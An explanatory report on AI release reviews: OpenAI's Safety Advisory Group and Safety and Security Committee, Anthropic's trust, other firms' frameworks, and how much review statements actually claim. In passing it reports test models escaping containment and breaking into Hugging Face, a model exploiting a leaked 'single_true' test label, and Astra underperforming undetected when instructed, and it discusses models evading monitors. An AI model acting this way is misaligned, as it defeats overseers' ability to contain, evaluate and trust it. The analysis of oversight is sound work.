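# How far to believe AI developers when they say an oversight body reviewed a model release

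## Release reviews and the bodies that carry them out

In a release review, a designated body examines a new AI model's test results and safeguards before the developer releases the model. The body may be a group of the developer's staff, a committee of its directors, a panel it shares with a business partner, or a trust whose members are outside the company. The reviews happen in private, and the public mostly learns of them through review statements, which are the developer's own claims that such a body reviewed, assessed or approved a release.

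OpenAI published *An update on our safety & security practices* on 16 September 2024, shortly after releasing a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company wrote that its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had "reviewed the safety and security criteria that OpenAI used to assess" o1's readiness for launch, as well as the results of o1's safety evaluations.

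OpenAI claimed only that the committee reviewed the criteria for assessing o1 and the results of its safety evaluations. It did not say that the committee agreed with the criteria, found the results reassuring or voted on anything, and it gave no date for the review. Further down the same post, OpenAI wrote that the committee and the board "reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 release", which adds the rest of the directors but still gives no verdict. A hurried reader will probably conclude that independent directors examined o1, judged it safe and approved its release. The review may have been thorough, but the wording fits a cursory one equally well.

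### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any model can do at the time. Models soon lose this status. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not be one now.

A release gives people outside the company access to a model, either all at once or in stages that begin with a few customers. A company can build a model without releasing it. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its new GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News quoted the company in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

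Models can also do damage without being released, and a review that starts only as a launch date approaches comes too late to prevent it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, called the incident the most significant test yet of how the company governs itself.

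Developers usually publish a system card with a frontier model, reporting its safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, that its cards cover safety evaluations, the limits of the model's performance, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

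The standard for a review normally comes from the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. Under the version in force when o1 came out, OpenAI scored each model on cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, both before and after applying safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a dangerous ability from turning into harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or restricting access to trusted users. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing it only if that score was "high" or lower.

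A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that, under the framework, requires stronger safeguards. For example, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI meant that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

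As Not For Private Gain pointed out, Astra reached the critical level before OpenAI had written safeguards for such models into the framework, as it had meant to do. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework, but in the meantime it was choosing Astra's safeguards as it went along. Without a written standard, a review body has to rely on its own judgement, or on management's, of what is good enough.

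### Who does the reviewing

The bodies differ most in what they can do when they object to a release. A body that can only advise may be disregarded by the person in charge. A body with the power to delay can hold a launch until someone has dealt with its concerns. If a body has a veto, the launch cannot go ahead without its consent. The power to replace directors does not stop a particular launch, but it lets a body change the people who answer for it.

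| Body | Who appoints it | Who sits on it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI | OpenAI itself | OpenAI staff from several departments | Advise the company's leadership |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC), OpenAI | The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Directors of that nonprofit | Advise, delay a release, and require safeguards up to halting it; cannot itself replace directors |
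| Deployment Safety Board (DSB), OpenAI and Microsoft | The two companies together | Representatives of both | Review before first release; no published veto |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), Anthropic | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Four outsiders with no equity in Anthropic | Advise, and appoint some of the directors; no stated power to delay or veto |

The SAG is the closest of these bodies to the actual tests. OpenAI described it as a "cross-functional body" that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership, but did not name its members or explain how it picks them. The members are employees advising their own superiors. Their role is also set by the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite. It has the SAG determine whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. According to Not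 For Private Gain, that job is missing from the narrower Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules.

A committee of directors such as the SSC stands above management, at least on paper. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. An Associated Press interview with Kolter, carried by Fortune (2025), described a four-person panel with authority to halt a release it finds unsafe. Its remit ranged from models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction to chatbots so badly designed that they harm people's mental health.

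The DSB came out of a commercial partnership. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own infrastructure and put them into its own products, so both companies had releases at stake. In a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and jointly defined capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff prepared "detailed artefacts" for the board, recording how the companies had identified, measured and managed the risks. The board had by then reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of any product built on the model. The paper described the board's purpose and documentation, but not what would happen if the board rejected a release.

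Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), as its outside check. Anthropic says the trustees are independent of management and investors, hold no equity, take no share of the profits and receive pay only for their time. Neil Buddy Shah chairs the LTBT. Its other members are Richard Fontaine; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic (2026) also announced that two founding trustees had finished their terms, and Shah credited them with helping to appoint directors such as Reed Hastings and Jay Kreps.

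The trust's real power lies in those appointments. The trustees also advise the board and management on critical decisions, especially those involving risk, but Anthropic mentions no power to stop a release in either announcement. The trustees are more financially independent than anyone on the SAG, but less involved in any given launch. If Anthropic's management released a model over their objections, their remedy would be to choose different directors when seats came up, which is slow compared with a launch schedule.

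### How OpenAI formed the SSC and then remade it

OpenAI's board created the SSC on 28 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had left the company earlier that month, and Leike had accused it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) announced that four directors would lead the committee: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness.

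The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so Altman helped write the advice, sat on the board that received it, and ran the company it concerned. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June, and OpenAI (2024) added Kolter in August.

The 90-day review led to the September post. OpenAI adopted recommendations that included independent governance for safety and security, and it remade the SSC with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. The post doesn't mention that Altman was off the committee, but Fortune (2024) does, adding that the committee could now delay launches as well as make recommendations. OpenAI says the committee exercises that authority "along with the full board", so Altman kept a say as a director.

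OpenAI reported the o1 review in the same post in which it wrote that the committee "will become" independent. As far as an outsider can tell, then, the committee reviewed o1 before that change, when its members included OpenAI's chief executive and senior employees and it could only make recommendations. Someone reading the post could easily credit the review to the new independent panel.

The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to pursue a stated mission as well as returns. The nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation, and the SSC is now a committee of the Foundation's board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board and attends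 the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Every other Foundation director at the time, including SSC members D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, joined both boards. Most members of the committee that could halt a launch therefore also had duties to the company proposing it.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the SSC, with a non-voting observer seat on the corporation's board. Christiano is the second director, after Kolter, to hold this combination of roles, and gives the committee another technical specialist, having led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and since evaluated frontier models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano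 added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### Three questions for any review statement

That standard is hard to meet for a claim about a private meeting. It is easier to apply if readers ask separately whether the review happened, whether the body was properly informed, and whether its view could have changed the decision. A developer can truthfully say that a review happened even if the body was poorly informed or had no power to change the decision.

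The evidence that o1 was reviewed is OpenAI's own statement. That statement carries some weight, because the company named a specific committee whose members would all have known if the claim were false. But having a review body does not prove that every launch went through it. The Indian outlet Madhyamam, in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, summarised a New Yorker investigation of April 2026 which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the DSB and against OpenAI's advice. If that account is right, Microsoft bypassed a working review process that the two companies had in place.

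Whether a body was properly informed depends on who briefs it and how much time its members have. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that company leadership would brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would also hear regularly from the safety and security teams. The committee's directors are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support their oversight, and could not establish whether, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had told them about its earlier containment failures.

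Staff can fill some of that gap if they feel able to speak. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC and the SAG, among others. They warned that how OpenAI handled their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They are in a dispute with the company and have reason to put it strongly. Still, directors who depend on management's briefings have few ways other than hearing from staff to learn what management left out.

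The answer to the last question depends partly on formal powers and partly on whether anyone has used them. In o1's case, the committee that OpenAI had set up in May could only make recommendations, so it could have stopped the launch only by persuading the rest of the board or the management. The SSC has more power today, at least on paper, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its power to halt releases a condition of the 2025 restructuring. The extent of that power is harder to determine, because it rests on a contractual right to approve the corporation's safety and security actions and, as Not For Private Gain noted, OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its understanding of which actions count.

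The best evidence that the committee's view can change a decision is Kolter's court testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before the final review had caused delays. Kolter also said that OpenAI had not pushed back. As of September 2026, neither Kolter nor OpenAI had made public which models the committee delayed, or why.

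## How a release review works, from test results to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the review procedure, which begins with staff testing the model and reaches Kolter's committee near the end. OpenAI published this version, the second, in April 2025 and had not replaced it by 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the GPT-6.1 model it later held back.

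Version 2 drops the "low" and "medium" ratings and the persuasion category that were in place when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI still tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical when it creates a new kind of threat without ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

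| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What OpenAI promises to record | What OpenAI promises to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The model, in a version that rarely refuses | Scores, compiled into a Capabilities Report | The report | The scope of the testing |
| Capability rating | The Capabilities Report | The SAG's view on whether the model has crossed a threshold, or a request for deeper tests | The SAG's decision and reasoning | Results for each tracked ability |
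| Safeguards | The Safeguards Report | The SAG's recommendation | The report, and the SAG's decision and reasoning | The safeguards, if the model is above High |
| Decision | The SAG's recommendation and reasoning | Release or no release | Why the remaining risk is acceptable | The reasons for the decision |
| Oversight | Whatever the SSC asks to see | Possible reversal by the board | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

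### From test results to a capability rating

The framework applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only staff use them, and to significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. It applies to smaller updates only if the model has become unexpectedly more capable. In doubtful cases, the SAG decides whether it applies.

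Staff begin with what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, automated tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. For each test, OpenAI chooses an indicative threshold in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model, the testers use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release.

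The published results for Astra give an idea of what reviewers have to work with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 48% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, above the indicative threshold of 36%, which was the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On a harder test, predicting whether three little-known bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals, Astra scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI introduced that test to look for Critical biological ability and wrote that setting a threshold for it was difficult. It settled on a preliminary figure after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's low score is reassuring only if that figure is about right.

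Staff compile the scores, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI says the rating reflects a judgement on all the available evidence, not the scores alone.

That discretion can make a rating more cautious than the scores alone would. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, and it tightened its controls before it had firm proof. The same discretion would also let reviewers explain away a worrying score, and an outsider could detect this only if OpenAI published both the score and the explanation.

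### Judging the safeguards

When a model crosses a threshold, or looks likely to, staff plan safeguards and describe them in a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm once released, match each one to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. They also note any important limitations in their information.

The report covers misuse by people separately from misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. On misuse, staff might argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch an attacker in time, or that only trusted customers have access. On misalignment, they might argue that the model can't cause severe harm alone, or that people and other AI systems would notice and stop it.

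The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. These options don't include simply recommending against release, though asking for safeguards that don't yet exist would have much the same effect. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep any further demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

The SAG assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no number or standard of proof for this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the AI safety newsletter ailabwatch, calls version 2 clearer and better structured than version 1. But it says the framework isn't "much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that safeguards work. So even if OpenAI truthfully says that the SAG found a model's safeguards sufficient, outsiders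 won't know how demanding the SAG was.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promises to do this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, to acknowledge the change publicly, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Even without such a change, the SAG considers the risk from other companies' models, so it might find the same safeguards inadequate one year and sufficient the next.

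OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a model reached Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August 2026 it held back its largest training run but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. On 1 September, it described the safeguards a model with Astra's abilities needed and, in the same post, concluded that Astra's were sufficient for release.

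Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying a standard and whether smaller-scale training counts as further development. Someone at OpenAI must have answered those questions, at least implicitly, but neither the September post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, named the person or body that did.

### Who recommends and who decides

The SAG sends its recommendation and reasoning to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It can reject the SAG's advice or decide without the SAG taking part, and OpenAI has added that the SAG has no ability to "filibuster".

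This rule makes practical sense because a slow committee shouldn't be able to block an urgent decision. But it isn't limited to emergencies, and the framework already has a fast track for those. The SAG is responsible for making a recommendation on every release the framework covers, yet leadership could launch a model before receiving one and argue that it had followed the rules.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may then reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a statement that the SAG recommended a release could describe a unanimous view or the chair's view alone.

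A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who opposes a launch may be opposing the person who decides whether they keep their seat. Members may still speak frankly, since they are senior staff with professional reputations and OpenAI may want frank advice. But they have mostly the same protection against pressure as any other employee. Anyone at OpenAI can report a suspected breach of its Preparedness Framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information.

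OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning but does not promise to document leadership's reasons for overruling it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 partly fills this gap by having OpenAI record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable developments might change that conclusion. These records would help an investigator reconstruct a decision. The public gets a shorter account, mainly in the system card, and OpenAI reserves the right to summarise or redact what it discloses about test results and safeguards.

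### The SSC's place in the two frameworks

Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework covers the SSC in a single sentence, which gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the power to review decisions and require reports and information from leadership. The next sentence gives the board as a whole the power to reverse a decision.

The appendix doesn't require leadership to wait for the committee before releasing a model. If OpenAI said the SSC had reviewed a release under these rules, the review could have come after leadership's decision or even after the launch.

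OpenAI wrote the appendix before its 2025 restructuring and has not updated it to include the SSC's power to halt a release, so someone who reads only the framework would underestimate the committee's formal power. But the restructuring terms don't specify when in a launch the committee normally sees the evidence.

The Frontier Governance Framework adds little on this point. When OpenAI released it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Section 6 of the newer document covers who is responsible for managing risk but doesn't mention the SSC. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee risk for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for further detail.

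The SSC does have a role when OpenAI changes the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's legal department manages the updates and presents material ones to the SSC and the Irish directors "for oversight". OpenAI then has to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI doesn't say that either body must approve the changes.

The two frameworks also use different scales. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it sorts models into three tiers instead of rating them High or Critical. For cyberattacks, the top tier has almost the same wording as Critical. A claim that a model passed review under "our framework" is incomplete unless OpenAI says which one it means.

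In August, OpenAI promised an update to its Preparedness Framework that will bring together safeguards for training and release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described most of the existing framework as dating from 2023, but OpenAI reworked its risk categories and introduced the two reports in 2025.

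Changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the same process as a release. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The chief executive, or a delegate, therefore makes the final decision on both what the rules are and whether a model meets them, unless the board intervenes.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy has a similar structure, and OpenAI acknowledged that its own two reports paralleled Anthropic's. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, staff wrote one report on a model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the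 LTBT.

Under the 2025 policy, the directors and trustees were told of a release decision and had the evidence beforehand, so they could object, but the release did not require their approval. The board did have to approve changes to the policy itself, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed. It did so in consultation with the LTBT, which had no vote.

Version 3, which Anthropic published in February 2026, was a major change. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors didn't. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and to submit some of those reports to outside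 reviewers.

Anthropic can now respond to a dangerous ability by adding safeguards, without being bound to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, which ran to 186 pages. A long published argument gives outsiders more to criticise than a short statement of compliance, but it is still the company's own argument that its safeguards are enough.

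The revision also exposed a weakness in any voluntary policy. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company most, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite the promise. If the people bound by a policy can amend it, reviewers can find full compliance with rules that the company relaxed a few months earlier.

Anthropic replied that a careful developer does little for safety by stopping alone. It argued that if others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument for the change, particularly if a developer at the frontier can do safety research that one further behind can't. But it doesn't answer the objection about process, because even if Anthropic was right to withdraw the promise, outsiders learned that it could. The best protection available was that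 the board had to approve the change, since the LTBT chooses some of the directors.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives its internal review bodies a more direct role in decisions. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", which are similar to OpenAI's thresholds, and sets alerts below them to warn that a model is getting close. When a model triggers an alert, staff write a plan to address the risk. In the February 2025 version, the company said a suitable internal body, such as its AGI Safety Council, would review and approve the plan.

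If a model reaches one of the levels, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind said it would make such a model generally available only after the appropriate body had found the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that are highly capable at AI research. On paper, Google's reviewers can withhold approval, while OpenAI's SAG can only advise. Both groups work for the companies whose models they review.

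Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have also published frameworks. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one it rated critical. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 assigns particular risks to individual "risk owners" and relies more on numerical targets, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Such targets are easier to check than a private committee's judgement, provided xAI publishes the results and the tests measure the right thing.

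### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The members of a review body depend on the staff who prepare the evidence. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 created a Preparedness team alongside the SAG. The team's job was to work out whether models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them.

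In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, repeated the report and added that the work had gone to senior staff in existing teams and that nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

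An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin added the denial to the article and admitted that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

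Both sides agree that different leaders now handle different risks. They disagree partly over whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team. Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. According to OpenAI, Jain does, or at least receives reports from everyone who has part of that view.

Specialists in each field may well produce better evidence on their own subject, but there is a danger that nobody examines how the risks combine. For example, a model that is good at both hacking and AI research might break into the systems meant to monitor it. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model that could bypass monitoring would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

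In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI doesn't say which team must write the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report, so it could reorganise the staff who prepare them without changing or breaking the framework.

### Where a review can happen on paper and still fail

A review can fail because the evidence arrives too late. OpenAI requires a Capabilities Report before a release but sets no minimum time between the report and the launch. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and that it was performing a new wave of adversarial testing. It released the model two days later. OpenAI reported that by then it had carried out new rounds of testing to validate its improvements. These tests may only have confirmed earlier results, but if they had revealed something alarming, reviewers would have had at most two days to deal with it.

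Sometimes a review body can't weigh warning signs because nobody recorded them. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

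Reviewers can also receive accurate figures without the context they need to understand them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one, and used that instead.

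In a biology test, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some pre-release versions worked out that there was only one, because the testers had left "single_true" in a label that the model could read. OpenAI found this by going through transcripts of the model's work, and then retired the test. It deserves credit for publishing both problems, but a director who had seen only a summary of the scores wouldn't have known to ask about them. The SAG may seek independent expert opinions on the evidence but doesn't have to. The SSC can demand any report, but first needs some reason to think that the report would be useful.

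Even an honest and thorough briefing may be incomplete if the model can hide its capabilities. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had not seen Astra do this to a comparable extent without being told to, and its other tests suggested that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. Still, the finding gives reviewers less reason to be reassured by a low score.

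A review may also examine a different version of the model from the one customers use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release versions of Astra. Testing an earlier version is often unavoidable, because outside testers need time and developers keep training models until shortly before launch. The results should still apply if the later changes are small. OpenAI's rules call for another look after larger changes, but deciding whether a change is large enough can be a matter of judgement.

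Products built on a model raise the same difficulty. On 29 September, nearly four weeks after the launch, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about dots, which are always-on agents that run on the model. Agents that work continuously may create risks that a review of the model in a chat window would miss. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It deems an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, so a report can go out of date while people are still using the model it describes.

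A review can avoid all these problems and still make no difference if the reviewers can't delay the launch. The SAG lacks that power, but the SSC has it under the restructuring terms. Kolter's testimony about a final review suggests that OpenAI normally consults the SSC before a launch, which is more than Appendix B requires. But the SSC is made up of part-time directors, who can delay a launch only if leadership tells them about it early enough, and OpenAI has published no deadline for telling them.

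## What review statements say

People outside OpenAI rarely see the SAG's recommendations or the SSC's questions, only the sentence or two that the company publishes about a review, usually in a system card or launch post. How much OpenAI has claimed depends largely on the verb. It could truthfully say that a committee "reviewed" a release that most members opposed, but not that the committee "approved" it.

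### A scale of claims

The table ranks the claims a developer can make about a review body, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What would have to be true | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| A process exists | The developer has set up a body to review releases | A charter or framework describing the body |
| Staff briefed the body | Staff gave it information about this model | The briefing paper, with its date and recipients |
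| The body reviewed the release | Its members examined that information | Minutes, or members' written questions |
| The body reached a finding | It answered a specific question, such as whether the model had crossed a threshold | A dated finding, with reasons and any dissent |
| The body made a recommendation | It told the person in charge what to do | The recommendation, dated before the decision |
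| The body approved the release | It had the power to refuse, and it consented | The rule giving it that power, and the vote or resolution |
| The body imposed a condition or delay | It asked for a change, and the developer made the change for that reason | The request, and the release plans from before and after it |

The weakest claim describes a review process without saying that any particular model went through it. For example, Google DeepMind promises approval in its rule on safety cases, but for any one model the rule shows only that a process exists. To make a stronger claim about a model, Google would have to say that the review body had accepted that model's safety case. If Anthropic's executives followed its 2025 policy, the company could truthfully say that it had briefed the trustees on a release, but not that they had approved it.

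A stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. Directors can approve a release without reading the papers, and a committee can delay one before reaching any finding. According to Kolter, the SSC did this when it asked for more information.

How much a verb like "approved" means also depends on the body's powers. OpenAI's leadership decides on releases, so the SAG can't approve one in the sense used here. Normally the strongest accurate claim is that the SAG recommended the release. The SSC can halt a launch, so it could also approve one, although OpenAI has published no rule requiring its consent.

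A false claim is riskier for a developer to make when it is specific. A claim that a body "reviewed" a release is hard to disprove because the word sets no minimum, and ten minutes at the end of a meeting might count. If OpenAI falsely wrote that its Safety Advisory Group had recommended a release, a single document could prove it wrong. An outsider can therefore reasonably give a specific claim more weight than a vague one, even without seeing the record behind it.

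### OpenAI's wording in 2024 and 2025

In its September 2024 statement on o1, OpenAI said only that the SSC had "reviewed" its criteria and test results. It went further in the introduction to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it released in April 2025. There it wrote that the SAG had "reviewed" the dangerous-capability test results and "determined" that neither model reached High in any of the three tracked categories.

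That finding concerns only what the models can do, which is a narrower question than whether releasing them was safe. But the framework requires no special safeguards for a model below High, so after the SAG's finding, the framework placed few restrictions on a launch.

OpenAI's website dates the card 1 March 2024. This must be a mistake, because OpenAI describes it as the first card under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which came out in April 2025. The error doesn't matter here, but anyone checking whether a review came before a launch would need more reliable dates.

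In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks online for a user. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that "we have decided" to treat the product as High capability in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

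OpenAI named the reviewer only much later in the card, in the section on safeguards. It wrote there that it had acted "in accord with the SAG recommendation" to treat the release as High, and that its internal Safeguards Report had informed the "SAG's finding" that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

These claims are more informative than the one about o3. According to OpenAI, the SAG made a recommendation about the model's abilities, the company followed it, and the SAG then judged the safeguards by the framework's standard. If this is true, OpenAI should have written records of both the recommendation and the judgment, since the framework requires it to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning.

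A month later, OpenAI used nearly the same wording in the introduction to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). "Similarly to ChatGPT agent", it had decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution.

### OpenAI's wording in 2026, before Astra

In its 2026 system card introductions, OpenAI wrote less about decisions and more about safeguards. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) introduces the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose one with "implemented mitigations" for High capability in cybersecurity. The introduction to the GPT-5.5 card, from April, calls that model's safeguards OpenAI's strongest to date. It also says that OpenAI separately tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation on the same underlying model, where "we judge" that the difference could affect the risks.

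OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) says GPT-5.5 Instant is the first Instant model that "we are treating" as High both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI used the same phrase that summer for its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and added that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement.

Treating a model as High means giving it the safeguards for that level. A developer can do this without concluding that the model has the ability, so a company acting on suspicion can use the phrase honestly. The phrase also gives a definite result, which "reviewed" doesn't. But it describes only what the company is doing, not who decided that it should, so these introductions contain no review statement to place on the scale.

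### What OpenAI wrote about Astra

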